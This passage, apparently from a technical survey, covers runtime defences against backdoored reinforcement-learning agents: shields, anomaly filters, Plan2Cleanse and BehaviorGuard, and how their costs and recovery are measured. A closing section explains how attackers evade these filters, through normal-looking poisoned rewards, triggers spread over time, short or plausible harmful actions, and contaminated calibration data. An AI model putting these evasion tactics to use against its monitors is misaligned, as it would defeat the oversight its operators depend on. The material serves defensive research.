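A shield of this kind can work with an already trained policy and needs to see only the policy's actions, so black-box access is enough. If the agent also ranks its actions, the shield can execute the highest-ranked one that the rule allows, which preserves more of a clean agent's skill. But a triggered agent's ranking comes from the harmful policy, so the action chosen this way may still do harm that the rule does not cover.

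*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the environment model. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could cause an overflow. The paper also notes that a shield cannot exist where there is no safe action. The designer then has to relax the requirement, for example by accepting a small probability of failure.

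That relaxation is more dangerous with a backdoored agent. In one of their examples, a risky action has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state, and the limit on the risk of reaching that state is 10% over the next four steps. The shield allows the risky action at each step, because the agent could avoid all further risk afterwards. An agent that takes it four times has a $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, chance of reaching the bad state. A clean agent may have little reason to do this, but an attacker could train a backdoored agent to take the maximum permitted risk at every step.

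### Safety filters and anomaly filters

Shields and Simplex monitors are safety filters, which block actions that would break a stated rule, regardless of which policy chose them or how common they are. *BehaviorGuard* and the imitation filter are anomaly filters, which block actions that differ from normal behaviour, whether or not they are dangerous. For the water tank, the two types can block different actions.

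| Proposed behaviour | Safety filter | Anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the valve at 50 litres, as in many clean episodes | Allows it | Allows it |
| Opening the valve at 95 litres, a mistake the agent also made in clean episodes | Blocks it | Probably allows it |
| Opening the valve unusually early because demand is exceptionally high | Allows it | May block it |
| Keeping the tank almost full after a trigger, which wastes energy | Allows it | Blocks it if the clean levels were lower |

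The last row shows the main weakness of a safety filter against backdoors. Many attacks make an agent lose a game or do its job badly, which may not break any safety rule. For example, a runner that turns around in Run to Goal has done nothing dangerous. A defender could add the rule "the agent must win", but no shield can guarantee a win against an opponent good enough to prevent it.

Könighofer and colleagues draw a related distinction between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A finite recording can prove that a safety property was violated. But if a delivery drone must reach its destination at some point, which is a liveness property, no finite recording of it flying in circles proves a violation. Adding a 30-minute deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. A shield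 can also block actions that would make success impossible, such as draining the battery too early. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to cars. Its filter checks whether a command still allows the car to pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, whereas earlier filters focused on hazards such as collisions.

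A filter that prevents harm may not raise the agent's return. In LavaWorld, a shield with the rule "never step into lava" would keep the backdoored agent alive. But if the trigger stayed active and the agent kept trying to enter the lava, it might never reach the goal, and its return would still be zero.

The LavaWorld trigger also changed the numbers in the observation, so the shield would need its own reliable view of the grid. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can fail along with the controller if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. Any safety filter facing a perturbation-based attack has this risk.

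Both types of filter can run on the same agent. The safety filter should run last, because a replacement action from a surrogate or a list of reference actions can also be dangerous. If the anomaly filter replaced a suspicious action with "open the valve" at 95 litres, the safety filter could still block it.

### Searching for triggers before deployment

A filter that compares expected rewards can respond to a backdoor that makes an agent lose without breaking any rule. *Plan2Cleanse*, by Chen and colleagues, works this way.

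The search for triggers treats the opponent's possible moves as a tree, where each branch is an action and each path is a candidate trigger. The suspect agent responds to each action in the simulator, and the search scores each path by the negative of the agent's reward, so paths that make the agent fail score high. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly tries paths and uses the results to choose which ones to try next.

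Joint commands are continuous, so the search cannot try every action. With a set probability, it picks an action at random from the whole range. Otherwise, it picks one from the region around the best action tried so far. This region contains all actions closer to the best one than to any other tried. If the search has tried −0.8, 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.5 worked best, the region runs from 0.3 to 1. The region usually shrinks as the search tries more actions nearby.

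The score of an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ combines the immediate damage with the worst damage found further along the path:

$$
Q(s_t,a_t) = -r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)
$$

Here $r_t$ is the suspect agent's reward, and the maximum is over the opponent's next actions tried so far. Taking the maximum instead of the average makes sense because a single harmful sequence is enough to reveal a backdoor.

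*Plan2Cleanse* then replays the best candidates to check that they really cause failure. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the agent has to fall. In the mobile network simulator, the malicious phone has to disconnect another phone that had a stable signal. In the ant version, the damage must exceed

$$
\text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD},
$$

where both statistics come from 500 random action sequences. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. If the median damage is 10 and the MAD is 2, a candidate has to cause damage of more than 21.9. For normally distributed damage, this is four standard deviations above the median.

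Chen and colleagues ran 500 searches with different random seeds, each limited to 1,000 episodes. The table shows the share of searches that found at least one working trigger. The O-RAN backdoors differ in how often they respond to their trigger.

| Environment | Random search | *PolicyCleanse* | *Plan2Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (humans) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
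| O-RAN, responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| O-RAN, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| O-RAN, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

*Plan2Cleanse* was much better than *PolicyCleanse* at finding backdoors that rarely respond, and about equal on those that almost always do. It was also faster in the contests, averaging 46 simulated steps per trigger in the humanoid game, against 765 for *PolicyCleanse*, and 384 in the ant game, against 1,296. It found no triggers in clean agents. Random search succeeded in more than half of its attempts in the ant game, which makes the ant result less impressive. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant has so few ways to move that it often performs the trigger by accident.

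The discovered sequences resemble the planted triggers but are not identical. In the humanoid game, their average distance from the planted trigger was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for sequences from clean play. *Plan2Cleanse* therefore stores a region around each harmful action instead of an exact sequence. It also marks as dangerous several states that led up to the failure, so it can respond before the trigger is complete.

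Patch triggers in Atari games need a different search, because there is no opponent. *Plan2Cleanse* divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over each in turn. If only one of the squares changes the agent's action when covered, that square gets a vote. Across four patch designs, between 70% and 94% of the votes went to the square with the trigger. Chen and colleagues use this location to decide when to replan. They also observe that painting over the trigger restores the agent's normal action, so a defender could cover the patch and avoid the computation that planning requires.

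### Replanning during play

In deployment, *Plan2Cleanse* checks each of the opponent's actions against the stored regions. The agent acts normally unless there is a match, in which case the filter does the following.

1. Load the current state into the simulator.
2. Simulate the next few steps using the suspect agent's own actions.
3. Repeat the simulation several hundred times, adding a little random noise to the agent's first few actions.
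4. Add up the discounted rewards in each simulated future.
5. Execute the first action from the future with the highest total.

The agent's original action is always one of the candidates, so a false alarm is usually harmless if the simulator is accurate. False alarms are more harmful in *BehaviorGuard*, which may replace a good action with an outdated one.

The candidates all stay close to the action the suspect agent proposes. The noise added to each joint command has a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95% of the changes are smaller than 0.2. Later simulated steps follow the suspect policy without noise. If the backdoor is already fully active, every candidate may therefore be a slight variation on the harmful action. This makes it important to act early, and Chen and colleagues accordingly describe the method as preventive.

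In the humanoid game, *Plan2Cleanse* raised the backdoored agent's win rate against an opponent using the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. Retraining the agent with *PolicyCleanse* raised it to 39.7%. A benign agent won 47.0% of its games against the same opponent, so the gain from *Plan2Cleanse* was 151% of the gap between the backdoored and benign agents (the recovery ratio).

A ratio above 100% suggests that the planner did more than cancel the backdoor. Looking a few steps ahead might improve any agent, but Chen and colleagues gave the planner only to the backdoored one. Running it with the benign agent would show how much of the improvement came from planning in general.

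The ant result was weaker, with a win rate of 31.3% for *Plan2Cleanse* and 40.3% for *PolicyCleanse*. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the game's fast movements and subtler trigger behaviour. The narrow range of candidate actions might also contribute. Finding a trigger does not guarantee a good response to it, since *Plan2Cleanse* found far more triggers than *PolicyCleanse* in this game.

In the mobile network simulator, *Plan2Cleanse* restored the average data rate to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second for the two less responsive groups of backdoors, close to the benign policy's 12.1. In Pong, recovery was weaker with larger patches. Each game ended at the first point, so scores could range from −1 to 1. The undefended agent averaged about zero, while the defended agent scored 0.99 with a 3 × 3 patch, 0.95 with a 4 × 4 and 0.75 with a 5 × 5.

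### The cost of planning

Each replanned action in the two contests takes 500 simulated futures of four steps, or 2,000 simulated steps. A robot that acted 50 times a second would need a simulator running 100,000 steps a second, with a policy decision at every step. The simulated futures are independent, so a defender could run them in parallel. In the humanoid game, performance levelled off with futures of four steps.

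The radio controller needs only 50 simulated steps per action, which took 26.1 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Chen and colleagues describe this as well within the O-RAN control cycle, although it is too slow for the fastest controllers, which act every 10 milliseconds. The filter runs these simulations only when an action falls in a stored region.

### What the planner depends on

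The test environments are simulators, so the planner could use an exact copy of the world. On a real robot, it would have to estimate every position and speed from sensor readings and predict how the scene will develop. Chen and colleagues argue that the method tolerates moderate errors because it plans only a few steps ahead, but they do not test this in an experiment. The planner also needs a model of the opponent's behavior. If the real opponent continues the trigger sequence and the simulated one does not, the planner will underestimate the danger.

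The filter can respond only to triggers that resemble those it found before deployment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with different random seeds. For the least responsive O-RAN backdoors, a single search fails 26.5% of the time. If searches were independent, three would all fail 1.9% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because some backdoors are harder to find and every search may miss the same ones.

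The planner also needs a reward that reflects the harm within the steps it simulates. Chen and colleagues tested the search with random noise added to the rewards, and again with a reward only at the end of each game. It still found triggers reliably in both contests, but these tests covered only detection, not replanning. With a reward only at the end, a four-step simulation would usually include no reward, so the planner could not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

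Some harm never affects the reward. For example, a backdoored radio controller might give one company's phones slightly better service at another's expense without changing the total data rate. Chen and colleagues let the defender define such outcomes by hand and add them to the reward. As with a shield, the defender then has to know in advance what kind of harm to look for.

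## Measuring the cost to reward

Whatever replacement action a defender chooses, the filter will sometimes use it when no trigger is present. An evaluation therefore has to weigh the return that a filter restores under attack against the return it gives up in ordinary operation. This takes four averages:

- $C_0$, the clean return without the filter
- $C_1$, the clean return with the filter
- $T_0$, the triggered return without the filter
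- $T_1$, the triggered return with the filter.

The clean cost is $C_0 - C_1$, the return that a user loses by running the filter when nothing is wrong. In the same notation, the recovery ratio is

$$
R = \frac{T_1 - T_0}{C_0 - T_0}
$$

A defender needs to know both the recovery ratio and the reward lost in clean play. Suppose an agent earns 100 points in clean play and 10 when triggered. Permanently replacing it with a simple controller that always earns 60 gives a recovery ratio of 0.56 but loses 40 points in every clean episode.

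### BehaviorGuard's returns

For *BehaviorGuard* in Breakout, Yu and colleagues report a clean return of 445.3 without the filter and 465.2 with it. The triggered returns are 33.1 and 517.8. The clean cost is $445.3 - 465.2 = -19.9$, so the agent scored 4.5% more with the filter than without it. The recovery ratio is

$$
\frac{517.8 - 33.1}{445.3 - 33.1} = \frac{484.7}{412.2} \approx 1.18.
$$

The table gives the same quantities for all nine tasks, as average scores for the first four and winning rates for the rest. QMIX and COMA are methods for training cooperative teams.

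| Task | $C_0$ | $C_1$ | $T_0$ | $T_1$ | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 465.2 | 33.1 | 517.8 | 1.18 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 775.1 | 114.1 | 783.2 | 1.10 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 1,672.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 | 1.00 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 1.09 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 47.8% | 0.97 |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 1.21 |
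| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 49.7% | 0.99 |
| Team trained with QMIX | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 96.9% | 0.97 |
| Team trained with COMA | 95.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 94.2% | 0.98 |

The nine ratios average 1.05. In this average, a surplus in Sumo offsets a shortfall in You Shall Not Pass. If every ratio above 1 counts as 1, the average is still 0.99.

### What a ratio above 1 can mean

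A ratio of 1.18 means that the agent scored higher with both the trigger and the filter than with neither, not that the filter removed more than the whole backdoor.

The standard deviation of Breakout scores across episodes is 125 points with neither and 119 with both, so the surplus of 72.5 points is smaller than the usual difference between two episodes. But each average covers 1,000 episodes, so its standard error is only about 4 points. The surplus is 13 times the standard error of the difference between the averages, so luck in individual episodes could explain it only if the episodes were far from independent.

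Differences between training runs or test runs may matter more. *BehaviorGuard*'s gate should almost never open in clean play, so the clean returns with and without the filter should be nearly equal. They differ by 52.9 points in Space Invaders and 1.6 in Pong. The filter probably did not cause these differences, but they are about as large as the surpluses under attack in the same games, which are 61.0 and 1.3. In You Shall Not Pass, the ablation test of the same method gives a defended winning rate of 50.2% instead of 47.8%, which raises the ratio from 0.97 to 1.05.

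The Breakout surplus is harder to dismiss. Yu and colleagues report the best of four settings, but the worst would still give a ratio of 1.14. Measuring recovery against the clean return with the filter, instead of without it, gives 1.12. They attribute ratios above 1 to "regularization effects" but do not test this explanation. The reference actions may help the agent whether or not the trigger is present. For example, a Breakout agent can get stuck returning the ball along the same path, and an occasional change of action might break the loop. Replacing the same share of a clean agent's actions would test this.

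The ratio also rises when the attack is weak, because the denominator is smaller. Against the untargeted attack in Breakout, the triggered return was 212.5 without the filter and 495.4 with it. This gives a ratio of 1.22, which is higher than for the targeted attack, although the defended agent scored 22 points less.

Yuan and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which their retraining method *SHINE* raised a triggered Breakout agent's score from 16.40 to 28.63. The clean score before retraining was 22.33, so the ratio of points gained by retraining to points lost to the trigger is 2.06. Yuan and colleagues suspect that retraining helped the agent generalise. Their trigger also lowered the score of an agent with no backdoor, from 27.50 to 19.50. That drop of 8.0 points is larger than the backdoored agent's drop of 5.9, so the backdoored agent's loss may have little to do with the backdoor.

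### The performance difference lemma

The false alarm rate alone does not determine how much clean reward a filter loses, because some needless interventions reduce reward far more than others. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduced the performance difference lemma, an identity that makes this precise.

Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the expected discounted return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected return when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses the rest. The difference, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is the advantage of action $a$. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that start in state $s_0$,

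$$
V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\; a \sim \pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right],
$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, with later visits discounted.

When $\pi'$ chooses the actions in an episode, the advantage of the action at step $t$ is, on average, $r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$. The proof multiplies this by $\gamma^t$ and sums over the steps. Every value term except $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ cancels against one from a neighbouring step, which leaves the return of $\pi'$ minus $V^{\pi}(s_0)$.

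The lemma requires both policies to act in the same Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) also requires a discount factor below 1 and bounded rewards. The version in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) requires $\pi$ to be stationary, meaning that it follows the same rule at every step and depends only on the current state. But $\pi'$ may be any policy, so this version covers a filter that counts alarms over the last five steps. If the agent itself has a memory, that memory must be part of the state. In a contest, the opponent's policy must stay fixed.

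Now let $\pi$ be the agent alone and $\pi'$ the agent with its filter. An agent's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so only the steps where the filter replaces an action $a$ with $b$ contribute to the clean cost:

$$
C_0 - C_1 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'}}\left[I\,\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,b)\big)\right]
$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the filter intervenes and 0 otherwise, and both returns are discounted. Game scores are normally undiscounted. For episodes of fixed length, the course notes *Performance Difference Lemma* give a version that adds up the advantages step by step without discounting. It leads to a simple product:

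$$
\text{clean cost} = \text{interventions per clean episode} \times \text{average loss per intervention}
$$

The second factor can vary widely in LavaWorld. With a limit of 100 steps, a needless intervention that turns the agent on open ground delays it by two steps, one to turn and one to turn back, and lowers the return by 0.018. A needless intervention that moves the agent into the lava might lower the return by 0.82, as much as about 46 needless turns. Two filters with the same false alarm rate can therefore reduce clean return by very different amounts.

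The states in the formula are those the agent reaches with the filter running. Counting alarms on recordings of the undefended agent may therefore give the wrong answer. A needless intervention can put the agent in an unfamiliar state, which sets off further alarms. The average loss can be negative if the replacement actions are better than the agent's own. The bound Ross and colleagues proved for occasional errors has the same structure, but it uses the largest possible loss instead of the average.

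The lemma also applies during an attack, as long as the trigger counts as part of the environment. The return a filter restores then equals the number of interventions times the average improvement over the agent's own action.

### Most alarms are false when triggers are rare

In Guo and Huang's Pong test against Q-Incept, *PolicyGuard* had an exact detection rate of 75.3% and a false alarm rate of 10.1%. If half of all steps were triggered, 88% of the alarms would be correct.

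Triggers should be far rarer in deployment. If a share $p$ of steps is triggered, the detector catches a share $r$ of them and the false alarm rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$
\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.
$$

Suppose 1% of 10,000 steps are triggered. The detector raises about 75 correct alarms on the 100 triggered steps and about 1,000 false ones on the other 9,900, so only 7% of its alarms are correct. If 0.1% of steps are triggered, the share falls to 0.7%. In Breakout, the detector caught 79.6% of triggered steps and flagged 9.7% of clean ones, so 8% of its alarms would be correct if 1% of steps were triggered.

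A clean episode of 200 steps would contain about 20 false alarms. At the same rate, a radio controller that acts every 10 milliseconds would have about ten false alarms a second. The loss of return depends on the replacement action that the defender adds. Halting at every alarm would make the agent useless. If each needless replacement lost 0.1% of the return, 20 of them would lose 2%, and if each lost 1%, they would lose 20%.

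If 1% of steps are triggered, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10.1% to 0.76%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real. A defender could reduce false interventions by acting only when at least three of the last four steps raised an alarm. If alarms were independent, this rule would cut false interventions to 0.4% of clean steps and still catch 74% of triggers that had lasted four steps. About two-thirds of interventions would then be justified. Because alarms cluster, the real improvement would be smaller.

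### Running time

Yu and colleagues also measured how long each defence takes on the four Atari games, with at most 2,000 steps per episode.

| Defence | Preparation | Time for 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.75 minutes |
| *BehaviorGuard* | 18.81 minutes to record normal behaviour | 16.22 minutes |
| Projection | 0.93 hours to compute the safe subspace | 1.29 hours |
| *BIRD* | 12.0 minutes to recover the trigger, 1.13 hours to retrain | 13.76 minutes |
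| *SHINE* | 4.80 hours to recover the trigger, 1.95 hours to retrain | 13.60 minutes |

*BehaviorGuard* made play 18% slower, while projection made it 5.6 times slower. The two retraining methods, *BIRD* and *SHINE*, take longer to prepare but don't slow play afterwards. On these figures, *BehaviorGuard* would use more time in total than *BIRD* after about 25,000 episodes, and more than *SHINE* after about 150,000. A controller that runs continuously could reach those episode counts, but its owner may be unable to retrain it.

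Times from different papers are not comparable. Yuan and colleagues report 12 hours for *SHINE*'s trigger recovery and 5 hours for retraining, but on a different graphics card. Average times also give little information about the longest delay on a single step, which is what matters for a controller with a deadline. *BehaviorGuard* spreads its work evenly over the episode, whereas *Plan2Cleanse* concentrates it in the few steps where it replans.

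### Benchmarks that disagree

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues compared their planner with three other defences on Atari games. The table gives average scores. Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger.

| Defence | Pong, clean | Pong, triggered | Breakout, clean | Breakout, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.033 | 22.93 | 16.25 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.867 | −0.037 | 8.22 | 6.45 |
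| *BIRD* | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Projection | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 1.000 | 0.950 | 22.93 | 20.50 |

*Plan2Cleanse* lost no reward in clean play because it never replanned when the trigger was absent. Its recovery ratio was 0.95 in Pong and 0.64 in Breakout. Projection had higher ratios under attack, 0.97 in Pong and 0.78 in Breakout, and lost only 6% of the clean Breakout score.

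Two other groups tested projection on Breakout and got very different results. Yuan and colleagues report only a triggered score for it.

| Test | Clean, no defence | Clean, projection | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 22.93 | 21.46 | 16.25 | 21.46 |
| Yu and colleagues | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 22.33 | – | 16.40 | 2.5 |

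In the test by Yu and colleagues, projection reduced the clean score by 52%. The agent scored about the same with and without the trigger, so projection neutralised the backdoor, but it also removed information the agent needed to play well. The clean score fell by 61% in Space Invaders and 46% in Seaquest. Yuan and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the best result, but a triggered agent still did much worse with projection than with no defence.

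The disagreement affects whether anyone should use the method. A filter raises the average return only if the share $q$ of triggered episodes satisfies

$$
q\,(T_1 - T_0) > (1-q)\,(C_0 - C_1).
$$

Based on the figures from Yu and colleagues, projection is worthwhile in Breakout only if more than 55% of episodes are triggered. The threshold drops to 22% with the figures from Chen and colleagues.

Several differences in set-up could contribute. Chen and colleagues stopped each Breakout game after 550 steps. An agent that misses the ball slightly more often cannot lose many points in such a short game, whereas the agents of Yu and colleagues played long enough to score over 400. Yuan and colleagues give a limit of 2,000 steps, but their undefended scores are close to those of Chen and colleagues, who chose their shorter limit to match those scores. One group may have counted game frames and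 the other the agent's decisions, since Atari agents commonly repeat each action for four frames.

The attacks also differed in strength. Chen and colleagues used backdoors made with SleeperNets and showed the trigger on 20% of steps in Breakout. Their undefended agent lost 29% of its score, compared with 27% for Yuan and colleagues' undefended agent and 93% for Yu and colleagues'. These differences affect the recovery ratio but do not explain why the clean costs differ.

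The amount of data used to compute the safe subspace could affect the clean cost. A subspace of the size that Bharti and colleagues used in Breakout needs about 20,000 distinct states, and one computed from too little data would lose useful detail. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues computed the subspace from only ten episodes, or at most 20,000 steps, many of them nearly identical. But Chen and colleagues allowed only 12,000 clean steps and still found a low clean cost, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

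The small loss of reward without the trigger needs confirmation. For each of two defences, projection and *BIRD*, Chen and colleagues report exactly the same scores and spreads with and without the trigger. This could happen if each defence removed every effect of the trigger and both tests used the same random seeds. Chen and colleagues may instead have tested these defences in only one condition and reported the results for both conditions.

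Reports of *SHINE*'s performance also disagree. Chen and colleagues ran its official code, adjusted the settings and exchanged several emails with its first author, but could not reach the published performance and left it out of their comparison. Yu and colleagues, however, report that *SHINE* scored 570.9 on Breakout with the trigger present, higher than *BehaviorGuard*'s 517.8. *SHINE* may depend on details of the agent or environment that its paper and code do not fully specify.

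The three groups do agree that Neural Cleanse performs badly. In all three tests, it lowered the clean Breakout score by at least 40% and also lowered the triggered agent's score. This agreement is a reason to avoid Neural Cleanse, but it doesn't help a defender choose among the better methods.

### Rare failures behind a good average

Rare but severe failures can have little effect on average return. Suppose a filter leaves 995 of 1,000 Breakout episodes unchanged but reduces the scores of the other five to zero. The average falls by 2.2 points, from 445.3 to 443.1, which is less than its standard error of 4 points. Even if 25 episodes scored zero, the average would fall by only 11 points, about the smallest difference that a comparison of two such averages could reliably detect.

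The published spread puts a limit on how many failures there could have been. If scores are never negative and have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of episodes that score zero is at most

$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}.
$$

For *BehaviorGuard* under attack in Breakout, the mean score $\mu$ is 517.8 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 118.7, so up to 5% of episodes could have scored zero. In Seaquest, where scores varied much less, at most 0.4% could have.

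The mean can also be a score that the agent hardly ever gets. Without a defence, the triggered Breakout agent had a mean score of 33.1 and a standard deviation of 81.7. An agent that scored zero in 86% of episodes and about 235 in the rest would have the same mean and standard deviation.

Evaluations could instead report the share of episodes that score below a fixed threshold, or the average score of the worst 1% of episodes. Tests on robot policies already come closer to this because they count failed runs. Even if 1,000 independent episodes contain no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level.

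## How attackers evade the filters

Filter failures that rarely happen by chance can become common when an attacker chooses when to attack. Each filter works only if the backdoor behaves in certain ways. For example, the harmful actions may have to last for several steps or differ clearly from the clean recordings. An attacker can try to avoid the behavior a filter relies on.

### Backdoors trained with normal-looking rewards

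Older attacks implanted the backdoor using rewards far outside the environment's normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports poisoned rewards from −5 to +6 under two such attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets. A simple range check during training would catch these rewards, and clipping them to the normal range makes both attacks much less effective. The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, keeps every reward within the normal range and alters the training record so that the attacker's chosen action appears to have led to good outcomes.

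With rewards restricted in this way, Q-Incept made agents take the attacker's chosen action on every triggered step in five of seven environments. It succeeded on 93% of triggered steps in a network-defence task and 62% in a highway-merging task, where the two older attacks never exceeded 6%.

Such an agent shows fewer of the signs of unusual rewards that some defences look for. Yu and colleagues compared *BehaviorGuard* with the retraining methods *BIRD* and *SHINE* on attacks of this type and on triggers spread over several steps. The table gives recovery ratios averaged across environments.

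| Defence | Standard attacks | Normal-looking rewards | Trigger over time, one agent | Trigger over time, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BIRD* | 0.883 | 0.641 | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| *SHINE* | 1.074 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.840 |
| *BehaviorGuard* | 1.054 | 1.090 | 0.981 | 0.953 |

*BIRD* and *SHINE* became much less effective when the rewards looked normal, while *BehaviorGuard*, which uses only action probabilities, stayed just as effective. Yu and colleagues don't report the returns behind these newer ratios, so some of them may look better because the attacks were weak.

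*PolicyGuard* uses rewards only to fit its model on clean episodes and needs none in deployment. Guo and Huang measured its AUROC against Q-Incept at 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout, almost the same as the 0.857 and 0.869 against *TrojDRL*.

Q-Incept also works with any trigger, so the attacker can choose one to evade a particular defence. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this undermines claims of universal protection for *BIRD* and projection, two defences that depend on what the trigger looks like. The radio controller tests by Uddin and colleagues support this argument. Projection restored only 0.1% of the return lost to a Q-Incept backdoor whose trigger resembled ordinary network problems.

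### Triggers spread over time

Spreading a trigger over time lowered *BehaviorGuard*'s recovery ratio only slightly, because the filter monitors the actions that follow a trigger, and the trigger's arrangement has little effect on those. In the single-agent test, a patch moved clockwise through the four corners of the screen in four consecutive steps, and the harmful actions began afterwards. In the team test, the trigger was a sequence of the agents' actions.

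A trigger spread over several observations is a greater threat to a defence that examines them one at a time. Every frame in the single-agent test still contained a visible patch, which projection might have removed. But if the trigger were a series of ordinary observations in an unusual order, each would pass. A filter with a memory, such as *PolicyGuard*'s recurrent network, at least has access to the order.

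### Brief, scattered or plausible actions

*BehaviorGuard*'s gate stays closed for the first four harmful steps, so a backdoor that acts in shorter bursts could escape it entirely. The published tests provide little evidence about such bursts, because the harmful behaviour in Guo and Huang's experiments continued until the end of the game once it had started.

The damage a short burst can do depends on the environment. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, but one wrong move in Frogger can lose the game immediately. In the highway task, the episode ends at the first crash. The tests of *BehaviorGuard* and *PolicyGuard* include Breakout but not Frogger or the highway task, so they favour filters that need a few steps to react.

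An attacker can also make the harmful actions less regular. The untargeted version of *TrojDRL* trains the agent to act randomly when triggered. Yu and colleagues tested it on four games, and the table gives the average scores.

| Game | Clean | Targeted attack, no defence | Untargeted attack, no defence | Untargeted attack, *BehaviorGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 212.5 | 495.4 |
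| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 357.1 | 760.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 716.6 | 1,668.8 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 20.0 |

Random actions did less damage than a single forced action. The agents kept 43% to 49% of their clean scores, compared with 7% to 16% under the targeted attack. The filter also restored all four scores to at least the clean level, although Yu and colleagues describe its performance against untargeted attacks as less stable. Isolated harmful actions separated by normal play would be a harder test than a patch that stays on the screen for most of the game.

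Some harmful actions look normal individually, as when a robot with the GoBA backdoor competently picks up the wrong object. Others are slightly worse than the best action but still plausible. An imitation filter with a threshold of 2 accepts any action that is at least 14% as likely as the most likely action under its cloned policy. If a backdoor took a poor but acceptable action at each of 200 steps, and each action reduced the return by 0.2%, the agent would lose 40% of its return without triggering an alarm. A lower threshold would reduce this loss but cause more false alarms.

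### When the clean baseline is wrong

Every anomaly filter is calibrated on recordings that are presumed to show normal behaviour. Uddin and colleagues found that triggers in the calibration data could disable projection completely, and a percentile threshold has a similar weakness. Suppose triggered steps always score higher than clean ones. If 2% of the recorded steps are triggered, a threshold at the 95th percentile still falls among the clean scores, and the filter marks every triggered step. If 10% are triggered, the threshold falls in the middle of the triggered scores, so the filter marks only about half of them. *BehaviorGuard* opens its gate only after five marks in a row. If the marks were independent, a given run of five triggered steps would then have a 1 in 32 chance of opening it.

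Contamination on this scale should be noticeable when the backdoor makes the agent fail, because the return in the recordings would drop. A defender can therefore check each episode's return before using the episode. The check doesn't help if the harm leaves the return unchanged, as when a radio controller favours one company's phones over another's.

A clean baseline can also become outdated, and the filter may then flag ordinary changes as attacks. Guo and Huang acknowledge that the test environment may differ considerably from the deployment environment. They evaluated *PolicyGuard* only in simulation, so nobody yet knows whether its uncertainty score remains reliable with noisy sensors and changing physical conditions.

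*TrustVLA* tested its filter on two harmless changes, a white patch in the corner and a grey one in the centre, each covering 10% of the image. The robot completed all 20 runs with each patch, and the filter raised no alarms. However, all 40 runs used the same task, and the result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 7%.

A filter's accuracy also depends on how its threshold is set. In a test on saved measurements, *TrustVLA* set the threshold from the maximum score in a stream of clean data, and its filter flagged 10 of 40 clean samples. Three other rules, which used unlabelled mixtures of clean and triggered samples, flagged none of the 40 and missed no triggered samples, but a defender would not normally have such a mixture before an attack.

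Regular recalibration keeps a baseline up to date but again risks contaminating it. The operator cannot be sure that live recordings are free of triggers, and an attacker who is active during recalibration could make the filter accept harmful behaviour as normal.

### Backdoors added outside training

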